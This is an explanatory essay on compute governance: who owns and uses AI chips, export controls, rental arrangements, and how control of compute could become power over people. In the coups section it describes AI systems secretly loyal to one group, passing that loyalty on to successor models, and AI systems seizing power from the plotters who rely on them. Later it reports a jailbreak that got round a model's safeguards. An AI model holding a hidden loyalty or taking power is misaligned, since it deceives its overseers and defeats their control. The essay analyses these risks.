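# Compute governance and the distribution of power between those who own computing resources and everyone else

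## What is compute, and what does it mean to govern it?

Compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence. Most of it comes from specialised processors, usually called AI chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Compute governance means using access to those chips, or information about them, to observe, steer or restrict AI. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, gives two examples of how governments already do this: the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several governments place legal requirements on models trained with more than a set amount of compute.

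AI has two technical inputs besides compute. Data is the raw material, such as text, images or recordings. Algorithms are the procedures, which cover both a model's design and how it learns. Compute carries out these procedures on the data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) calls these three inputs the "AI triad" and adds human talent as a fourth, since people have to produce the other three.

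The inputs can partly substitute for one another. A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer calculations, and a developer with more compute can try out more algorithms. But they differ greatly in how easily they spread. Someone who downloads a dataset or a published algorithm can pass it on with almost no effort and still have it. A chip can only be in one place, and while one customer is using its capacity, nobody else can. Governance has focused on compute mainly for this reason, but also because large collections of chips are easy to detect and count, and the chips come from very few suppliers.

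Compute has also driven much of the recent progress in AI. The compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 350 million in the thirteen years before Sastry and colleagues wrote, doubling roughly every six months. Developers paid for this growth because the returns were predictable. A model's error at its training task (for a language model, guessing the next word) falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase, a pattern described by what researchers call scaling laws. These laws are much less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

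### Training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks. A neural network consists largely of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training sets those numbers. The model makes predictions as it works through a huge body of data, and after each batch the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make its next predictions slightly less wrong. Developers then refine the model with further rounds of training. Inference is running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to questions, without changing its weights.

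Training a large model uses thousands of closely connected chips for weeks or months. Producing a single answer with the trained model, which is called inference, takes very little computing by comparison. Sastry and colleagues suggest that one copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs a great many copies. In estimates from around 2021 cited in the same paper, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of AI computing, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 per cent.

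OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and in 2024 most of its R&D compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. So the training compute that developers or outside analysts report for a model is much less than the compute used to develop it.

Training compute mostly affects power through who can make a capable model, and inference compute through how much work anyone can get out of one. A person with a few chips can run a few copies of a finished model, while a company with a million chips can run enough copies to have something closer to a workforce.

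### Counting compute

Compute is measured in operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual abbreviation is FLOP, for floating-point operation, after the format in which computers store the numbers. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s: the size of a training run is measured in total operations (FLOP), and the speed of a chip in operations per second (FLOP/s).

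Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform at most about 990 trillion operations per second at the precision that Sastry and colleagues use for their estimates. They assume that a real training run achieves about 30 per cent of that peak, and they estimate that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations. At that rate, a single H100 would need more than two thousand years to train GPT-4, and 25,000 of them would need about a month. The largest training runs have since grown, and probably passed 10^26 operations in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report, as summarised by the law blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*.

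Chip counts are hard to compare because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. The common solution is to convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has a ratio of about 2.3, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The world's stock had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch announced the dataset in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. One million could run dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

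The H100-equivalent is a flawed unit because it is based on chips' specifications on paper. A chip also needs memory and fast links to neighbouring chips, and for inference these can matter as much as raw arithmetic. Epoch's index page *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while ordinary compute capacity grew 2.6 times. A count of H100-equivalents is therefore a fair guide to who has more chips, but a less reliable guide to how much work those chips can do.

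### Frontier, open-weight and local models

A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest achieved at the time. GPT-4, for example, was a frontier model in 2023 but is far from one now.

Models also differ in what outsiders can access. With a closed model, users send in text and receive text back, but can't see what happens in between. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines the term strictly, as a release of the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the model's design, and enough code to run it on any input. The definition doesn't require releasing the training data, which the developer may well keep private. The June edition of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that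 open-weight models have trailed the most capable closed models by about four months since January 2026.

A local model is an open-weight model that someone runs on hardware they own, such as a gaming card, a workstation or a phone. The difference between "open-weight" and "local" matters for the distribution of power, though many discussions treat them as the same thing. The largest open-weight models are too big for ordinary home equipment, so most people who want to use one must rent chips from a cloud company. They no longer need the developer's permission, but they depend on the owner of the chips. Someone with a local model depends on neither, at least once they have paid for the hardware.

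### What governing compute involves

Sastry and colleagues describe compute governance as a way of strengthening three capacities: visibility, allocation and enforcement.

Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI, and how. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required American companies to notify the government of any training run above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s at the speed given above. Before the order, the government had typically learned of a new frontier model when the public did. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

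Allocation means changing who has compute, and so who can build what. Governments can supply compute, as the United States did when it set up a National AI Research Resource for academics and others outside the large companies. They can also withhold it, and the American export controls are the most consequential case so far. But smugglers can get around such controls. Epoch AI estimates that they had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000, or about a third of all the compute in the country.

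Enforcement is the ability to prevent or respond to violations of rules about AI. It includes ordinary fines and prosecutions, but the more novel proposals would build the rule into the chip. In one of them, a small secure processor on each AI chip would hold a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically. If the licence lapsed or the owner broke its conditions, the chip would slow down or stop. Sastry and colleagues called such ideas highly speculative in 2024, and *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) still described enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals rather than designs that an engineer could build.

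The capacities overlap in practice. A regulator that cuts off a company's chips because the company broke a safety rule is using allocation to enforce the rule. Companies can govern compute too. Sastry and colleagues count decision-makers at AI companies among the "policymakers" who might do so, and a cloud provider already does a little of it when it checks its customers' identities or turns some of them away.

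The paper's proposal is also narrower than the word "compute" might suggest. It would leave consumer devices alone and concentrate on industrial-scale AI computing. The paper estimates that data-centre AI chips made up less than one per cent of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how such rules turn out. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and other co-authors raise this point themselves and call the resulting suspicion healthy.

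### Power, and three kinds of concentration

Owning many chips gives a company a useful asset, but does not necessarily give it power over others. Here, one party has power over others when it can decide things for them and they cannot resist, leave or replace it. It might decide what they are allowed to build, what they pay, or whether they keep a service their work depends on. Power is concentrated when only a few people or organizations have such power.

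Discussions of "concentrated AI" often blur three meanings that Matthew Barnett separates in *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*. AI development is concentrated if a handful of organisations produce most of the leading models. AI services are concentrated if a handful of providers host the models and sell access to them. Control is concentrated if a handful of people determine what AI systems do; in the extreme case, every major system obeys one government or one person. One kind of concentration can exist without the others. A few developers could license their models to hundreds of hosts, or a few hosts could serve a billion customers who each set their own tasks. Barnett thought that development was clearly becoming concentrated and that services were probably heading the same way, but that control remained fairly diffuse because so many users decide what to do with the systems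 they rent.

A reader of the essay objected that the three form a chain of dependency. Whoever holds the models and the hardware can cut everyone else off, so users have control only as long as the owners allow it. Barnett answered with the example of Amazon's cloud business. Amazon ultimately controls its servers, but it depends on customers' payments and could not use all that capacity itself, so in practice it lets customers run more or less what they like. Contracts and law could further strengthen the customers' position, much as they protect people who keep their money in a bank.

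This is a good answer as long as the owner needs the customers. It is weaker for an AI developer than for Amazon, because a developer that already devotes half its compute to its own research has an attractive private use for the rest. Barnett concedes that control that looked diffuse might turn out to have been concentrated all along, and that a government could always nationalise the systems. His distinction accurately describes who directs AI on an ordinary day, but the objection is about conflicts, in which owning the hardware may matter much more.

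Compute governance gives someone other than the owner a say over the hardware. This could protect the people who depend on that hardware, but it could also add another party they cannot resist or replace. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of collective ownership in AI, observes that the properties that make compute useful for control also make it easy to enclose, because whoever can easily meter a resource can easily deny it to others. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the mechanisms most capable of verification and enforcement attract the most severe political objections, and holds that better engineering alone cannot remove this conflict. It also reports a concern that countries without their own AI compute have little prospect of influencing AI by this route.

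Does owning compute give companies and governments power over other people, or only a large share of a valuable market? If it does give them power, does governing compute limit that power or transfer it to whoever governs?

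## Who owns large-scale compute, and who uses it?

Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own most of the world's AI compute. These five American companies are called hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI estimates that they held 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google was well ahead of the others, with the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Nearly 4 million of those were TPUs, which Google designs for itself. The other four got most of their compute from Nvidia.

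Companies rarely say how many chips they have bought, so all of these figures are estimates, and some are much firmer than others.

### From chip sales to owners

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold from the designer's revenue and typical prices, then divides them among the buyers. This is easy for in-house chips, because all TPUs go to Google and all Trainium chips go to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to divide, because Nvidia has said that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each of them spends. Epoch AI therefore relies on financial analysts, who attribute about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue through 2024 to Microsoft and about 11 per cent to Meta. It then compares the results with the companies' reported capital spending on buildings and equipment. Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share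 to about 13 per cent for 2025, because at 11 per cent, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen during an AI building boom.

This method counts a chip when the designer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. Epoch AI also assigns a data centre's chips to the technology company that runs it, even if outside investors own part of the data centre or it serves as security for a loan. A significant minority of the world's compute is categorised as "Other", which nobody has fully broken down.

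Epoch AI revised the ownership data twice in April 2026. One revision added an estimate of the Nvidia chips smuggled into China. The other removed about a million H100-equivalents that Epoch had counted twice because it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". Epoch's newsletter had at first put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 per cent. Removing the duplicates from a total of some 21 million raises the share from two-thirds to 70 per cent, which probably explains most of the difference between the two versions. The share rose over time by a similar amount in both.

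The end of 2025 is the latest date for which the shares are comparable, because the figures for early 2026 were not final when Epoch did the analysis. The five companies surely still own most of the world's AI compute, but the evidence since then is mixed on whether their share is still rising. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments in one quarter of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That would normally increase Google's share, but Broadcom was also planning to sell TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers.

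### Who uses the chips

The owner of a chip is often not the company that uses it. In September 2026, Epoch AI published separate estimates of how much compute each of five leading developers uses. The estimates cover research, training and inference, regardless of who owns the hardware.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (median, H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range | Where the chips come from |
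|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly Meta, some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

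The estimate for OpenAI is the best supported because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres can draw, which was 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert that power into a number of chips. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and supporting equipment. One of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips needs about 2,090 watts but does two and a half times as much computation. Epoch assumes that OpenAI's mix of chips resembles what Nvidia was selling at the time, and divides up the power accordingly. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion for 2025 and the hourly rental price of a chip, gives 1.64 million H100-equivalents, very close to the first result.

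The estimate for Anthropic is less reliable. It rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its own investors, so the source is not neutral. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and implies that this was about three-quarters of OpenAI's, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 per cent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Both figures could still be accurate, because Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many of Amazon's and Google's chips, which may be cheaper to rent than Nvidia's.

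It is hard to estimate how much compute Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs have, mainly because outsiders don't know how Google and Meta divide their chips between these AI laboratories and the rest of the company. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. DeepMind shares the other half with Google's other uses of AI, including choosing which advertisements people see. So although Google owns far more compute than OpenAI rents, DeepMind may well have less than OpenAI.

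The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation was slower and only 12 million were running, the share is about half. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had similarly concluded in May that the five developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

Some of the rest goes to recommendation systems, which rank posts and advertisements on sites such as Instagram and now use large models of their own. Other likely users include smaller language-model developers, people running open-weight models, and companies working on video, biology or robotics.

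The leading developers' share may not stay this low. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple what they have each year while the world's stock triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. This is only an illustration, and Epoch stresses that the two companies could not keep growing so quickly without a transformation of the economy, because once they held most of the world's compute they could grow only as fast as chip production. But the early signs fit it. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

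### What renting means for OpenAI and Anthropic

Two of the three largest users in the table own almost none of the chips they depend on. They could therefore grow very fast without first building data centres, but they also rely on companies that compete with them. Google supplies Anthropic while developing its own Gemini models, and Microsoft and Amazon also have divisions that build models.

In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent computing capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. The deal covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the larger Colossus 2. It may cost up to $15 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025.

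A developer has even less say over the chips when customers reach its models through another company's cloud. If a business uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's service, Microsoft runs the hardware. OpenAI received 20 per cent of the revenue from these sales until the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026, and now receives nothing. Anthropic instead pays for the compute, books the revenue as its own, and reportedly gives the cloud companies about half of its gross margin. Epoch AI points out that in such cases the developer may not be able to move the chips to research, even if it badly needs them there.

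But a lease also binds the owner. 台灣產經新聞網's *OpenAI與Anthropic形成雙強格局 Google算力策略失誤跌落第五* (2026), a Taiwanese news story about a report by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis, describes Google's agreement to provide Anthropic with up to a million of its TPUs, with no clause that lets Google take them back. SemiAnalysis called this a structural mistake because it left Google short of chips for training its own models. If that is right, the world's largest owner of compute cannot freely use a good part of it, and companies that rent compute have more secure access than the word "renting" suggests.

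The protection covers only chips that the tenant already has under contract. A developer that quadruples its compute every year must negotiate with owners for three-quarters of next year's supply. The terms have been getting worse for developers. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 per cent since the start of the year. OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by adding suppliers. OpenAI has signed with Google and Amazon, and Anthropic with CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips. Anthropic also planned to buy a large number of TPUs outright in 2026.

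Amazon also depends on Anthropic. It built a data center campus in Indiana for Anthropic, with about 700,000 of its Trainium2 chips. Anthropic is by far the largest outside customer for those chips, so Amazon could not easily find other customers to use the campus.

Smaller customers have far less bargaining power. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, start-ups that wanted to build models during the 2023 chip shortage had to get credits or make some other deal with a large technology company, or else use a model hosted by a firm that had such a deal. Google said that 70 per cent of generative AI start-ups were using its cloud, though the institute advised readers to treat that figure with caution. Shortages have since returned. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) warned in May that rising chip costs could price out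 researchers and scientists, and asked Congress to pay for more public compute.

### The companies behind the chips

The hyperscalers also depend on other companies. Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google and Amazon supplied much of the remainder, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). None of the three manufactures its own chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost every leading AI chip.

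TSMC prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that can produce and focus it. The number of important companies therefore falls as you move back along the supply chain, from five large owners of compute to three main chip designers, then to one manufacturer and one maker of its most critical machines.

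Besides its printed circuits, an AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds it data quickly enough to keep it busy, and advanced packaging, which joins the processor and the memory into one unit. TSMC also runs the main packaging process, and Epoch AI tracks its output alongside memory and finished silicon because a shortage of any one can hold up the rest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reported that all three were under growing strain by May 2026. CNAS called chip production a binding constraint on how fast anyone could add compute, since new factories take years to build. A hyperscaler may therefore be unable to get a million more chips even if it has the money for them.

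China has tried hardest to build an alternative supply chain, but it is still small and relies on parts from the existing one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028 if Huawei cannot buy foreign memory.

### Which countries have it

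Epoch AI estimates that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, which leaves less than a fifth for all other countries. The American lead has been growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78 per cent. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but they are much weaker on average. One of its largest data centres, which Huawei built in Inner Mongolia with its own chips, has an estimated 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

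These estimates rely on customs records, which are fairly reliable because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging and then cross a border, but less so when someone hides the cargo. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent with large-scale smuggling around American export controls. Smuggling also helps explain why estimates of China's share differ. Epoch's first published data on owners put Chinese companies' share of the world's compute at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips. Adding its median estimate of smuggled chips raises the Chinese share to between 8 and 10 per cent.

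Few other countries have much large-scale compute. In a May 2025 survey of large AI computing clusters, Epoch AI found that Germany, Japan and France, long leaders in scientific supercomputing, now played only marginal roles. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country, though most were not built for AI. According to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* (2026), people in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure. Most of the world's users therefore send their requests to machines that their own governments cannot inspect or switch off.

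A country can also host a data centre without controlling who uses its computing power. American hyperscalers often build abroad, and Chinese companies rent capacity outside China. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and record, for each country, whether its companies are involved and whether the work happens on its territory. The two often differ. Swiss companies hold nine positions in the chain, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while four are located in Vietnam. Liu and Turobov conclude that neither company involvement nor location is enough to give a government control. A country that hosts an American company's data centre can tax it, regulate it or cut off its electricity, but the company decides who gets the chips and must also obey the US government.

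### Is control over compute widely distributed?

Five companies held 63 per cent of large-scale AI compute in 2024. Sastry and colleagues wrote that year that control over computation was "fairly widely distributed". That is true of computing in general, since billions of people own phones and computers, but it was already doubtful for large-scale AI compute.

The strongest argument for the statement today is that no single company owns close to a majority of the world's AI compute. Google, the largest owner, has about a quarter and has leased much of it to others. The five hyperscalers compete, so a developer that one of them turns away can try another, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown by using several suppliers. More than half of the compute probably goes to uses other than building or running the leading developers' models.

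This is real distribution, but only among a handful of very large companies, all under the same government. A customer who falls out with Microsoft can go to Oracle, but if the United States government wants to cut a customer off, all five hyperscalers and Nvidia must follow American law.

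## How does control of compute become power over other people?

A company or government with enough chips can use them to do work it used to need people for, including the work of soldiers and officials. It can keep the strongest models for itself or share them only with users it chooses. It can also make money when others use AI, because every model has to run on somebody's hardware. Owners and developers already restrict access and make money this way. Replacing enough workers and soldiers to change who holds power would require AI that can do nearly all of their work, including physical work, which nobody has yet.

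### Replacing workers

Employers and governments have to listen to workers because they depend on their work. When train drivers strike, the trains stop, and the employer or the government has to negotiate. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that people would lose this bargaining power if AI could do their jobs.

Drago and Laine start from the premise that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state funded by taxes on its citizens' work earns more when they are healthy and educated, so it has a financial reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms give their engineers high salaries, shares and free laundry because a competitor would otherwise hire them.

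Oil weakens these incentives. A government funded by oil gets much the same revenue whether or not its citizens can read. Political scientists call such countries rentier states, and the tendency of resource-rich countries to grow slowly and stay poor is known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a similar effect, because once chips do most of the work, companies will earn their money from AI, governments will tax those companies, and neither will gain much from investing in people. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards these oil shares as a sign that the curse had begun.

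They think AI would be worse than oil in two ways. An oil state still needs some people to run its wells, army and ministries, whereas advanced AI and robots could replace people in all of these. Oil also runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop the rest of the economy, as Saudi Arabia is trying to do, and AI's owners would lack that reason.

Control of compute is harder to maintain than control of oil. Whoever controls an oilfield can often pump it for decades, while AI chips fall behind newer ones within a few years. Their owner then has to buy replacements through a supply chain that crosses several countries. A government that fell out with its chip suppliers would keep the chips it had but could not easily replace them.

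If one H100 could do as much work in an hour as one person, the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running at the end of 2025 could do the work of 67 million people on a 40-hour week, because chips can run all 168 hours. That is about 2 per cent of the world's workforce. The one-to-one ratio is only a guess, since a large model needs several chips but can work on many tasks at once. If the stock of chips grew 2.6-fold each year, it would match the entire workforce in a little over four years.

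The weakest part of the argument is that it requires AI to replace nearly all human workers. If AI did 90 per cent of the work in a power station, the people who did the other 10 per cent could still shut it down by striking. There would be fewer of them, but each might have more leverage than before. Drago and Laine answer a related objection, that some jobs will always go to people because customers prefer human workers. They reply that parents may well want human teachers, but a state that gains nothing from educated workers has little reason to pay for schools. This is a good answer for teachers, but it doesn't apply to workers whom the owners of AI need themselves.

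The resource curse also varies more between countries than its name suggests. Drago and Laine compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had its own long-serving autocrat. Oman reduced child mortality from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea still had an infant mortality rate of 109. Norway was already a stable democracy with a competent bureaucracy when it found oil, and it saved the proceeds in a fund now worth over $300,000 per citizen. One reader who commented on *The Intelligence Curse* rejected the standard story of the resource curse entirely.

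Institutions therefore seem to matter at least as much as the source of the money. The United States has most of the world's AI compute and was a democracy long before it had any, which is somewhat reassuring. Drago and Laine accept that good government can beat the curse, but doubt that many countries can copy Norway. They are also pessimistic about autocracies. Fear of revolt has sometimes persuaded autocratic rulers to share the money, but Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make rulers much less afraid.

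### Replacing soldiers and officials

Even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, examines what could happen if AI systems replaced them. Today, coup leaders have to persuade some soldiers to join and the rest not to intervene. This rarely works in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If AI systems that obeyed only one person replaced the soldiers, that person would not have to persuade anybody.

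Compute matters mostly at the start of the process of gaining power over other people. As training runs get more expensive, fewer organisations can afford them. Forethought cites an estimate that the largest runs will cost over a billion dollars by the start of 2027. The leading organisation can use its advantage to buy more chips, and a government might merge the remaining projects into one for security reasons. Within a project, senior people could keep the most capable systems for themselves and give their own work a larger share of the chips. Forethought calculates that one project might be able to run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level AI by 2030, if each copy needed no more computation than a human brain.

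A small group with that much AI labour could get expert advice on propaganda or on gaps in a constitution. It could design new weapons, or hack the ones the armed forces already have. It could also train AI systems to have a secret loyalty, so that they appear to serve whoever buys them but actually obey someone else. If these systems helped to develop the next generation, they could build the same loyalty into it. An army might eventually buy AI systems whose secret loyalty began years earlier, in systems that nobody was inspecting for military use.

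Unless a group secretly builds its own army, the military routes to a coup depend on the armed forces having already replaced many soldiers with autonomous weapons. But Forethought points out that they need not have replaced all of them, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

Forethought worries most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. A president who owned no chips could still buy military AI from a company and insist, as commander-in-chief, that the AI obey presidential orders. Who owns the data centres therefore matters less here than whether the president needs the consent of several independent suppliers. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from more than one provider, and that nobody be able to direct enough of it to carry out a coup.

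An AI supplier can refuse a government, much as a soldier can. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes how Anthropic declined to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". A government that can punish one supplier and switch to another has more options than one whose soldiers all refuse together.

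The main problem for anyone plotting to seize power with AI is whether they can trust the AI systems. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that such a person would have to rely on these systems and would have few people left to keep them in check. If the systems had aims of their own, they could take power for themselves. This risk might deter careful plotters, but careless ones could still try. Forethought itself expects that such a coup could succeed for a while before the AI systems turned on its leaders. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* raised a similar objection, that if AI can run the whole economy, we may have lost control of it before anyone has to worry about wages.

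Forethought's scenarios require AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. AI was far below that level in April 2025, but within a year it came close in hacking.

### Deciding who gets the strongest models

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release it to the public. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described the model as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting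 the flaw.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software. They were to use it for defence and would share up to $100 million of free usage. After that, they would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Anthropic had a good security argument for giving the model to selected partners first. A flaw is dangerous until someone has found it, written a repair and installed the repair on the affected machines. If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have started using it at once, while repairs would have taken weeks or months. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Simon Willison, an independent software developer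 who had no access himself, found the risks credible and thought the delay was a reasonable tradeoff for giving trusted teams a head start.

The arrangement still let one company, Anthropic, choose the partners and set the terms. ProMarket mockingly called the partners the "AI Avengers", a private league of corporate titans with exclusive use of the model. Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* was more sympathetic, since Anthropic's founders had wanted a safety-focused company to be the first to meet such dangers, but it also noted that one effect was to centralise power. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objected to restrictions from both Anthropic and the government, arguing that they concentrate control in a few companies and draw attention and money away from making software harder to attack.

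Compute makes this kind of gatekeeping possible because few organisations can afford to train a rival model. A closed model also stays in data centres that the developer uses, so the developer can withdraw access at any time. Anthropic could do this even though it rents most of its chips. The chip owners also benefited from the arrangement. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, as were the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, and other participants could reach the model through the three companies' clouds. Including these companies made sense because so much of the world depends on their software, but it put companies that already had a great deal of compute among the first to get the strongest model.

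On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it would give about 150 more organisations, based in over 15 countries, access to the model. A week later it released Fable 5, a public version with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how quickly the company had gone from giving a handful of organisations access to a general release.

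Then the US government showed that it could overrule the company. On 12 June, it ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the successor to the preview. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said that it could comply only by turning off both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

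Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the government seemed worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to use a transparent and fair legal process, and said this was not one.

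The interruption affected some users more than others. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the security company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco could still use the earlier preview, while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. Two weeks after the order, the government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, as the South China Morning Post reported in *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026).

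The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide. By then Anthropic had promised to let federal authorities test its frontier models before release, and to assign teams of its researchers to the government's concerns. Bove describes this as a fragile truce. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors now had to consider that the government might turn Anthropic's models off again.

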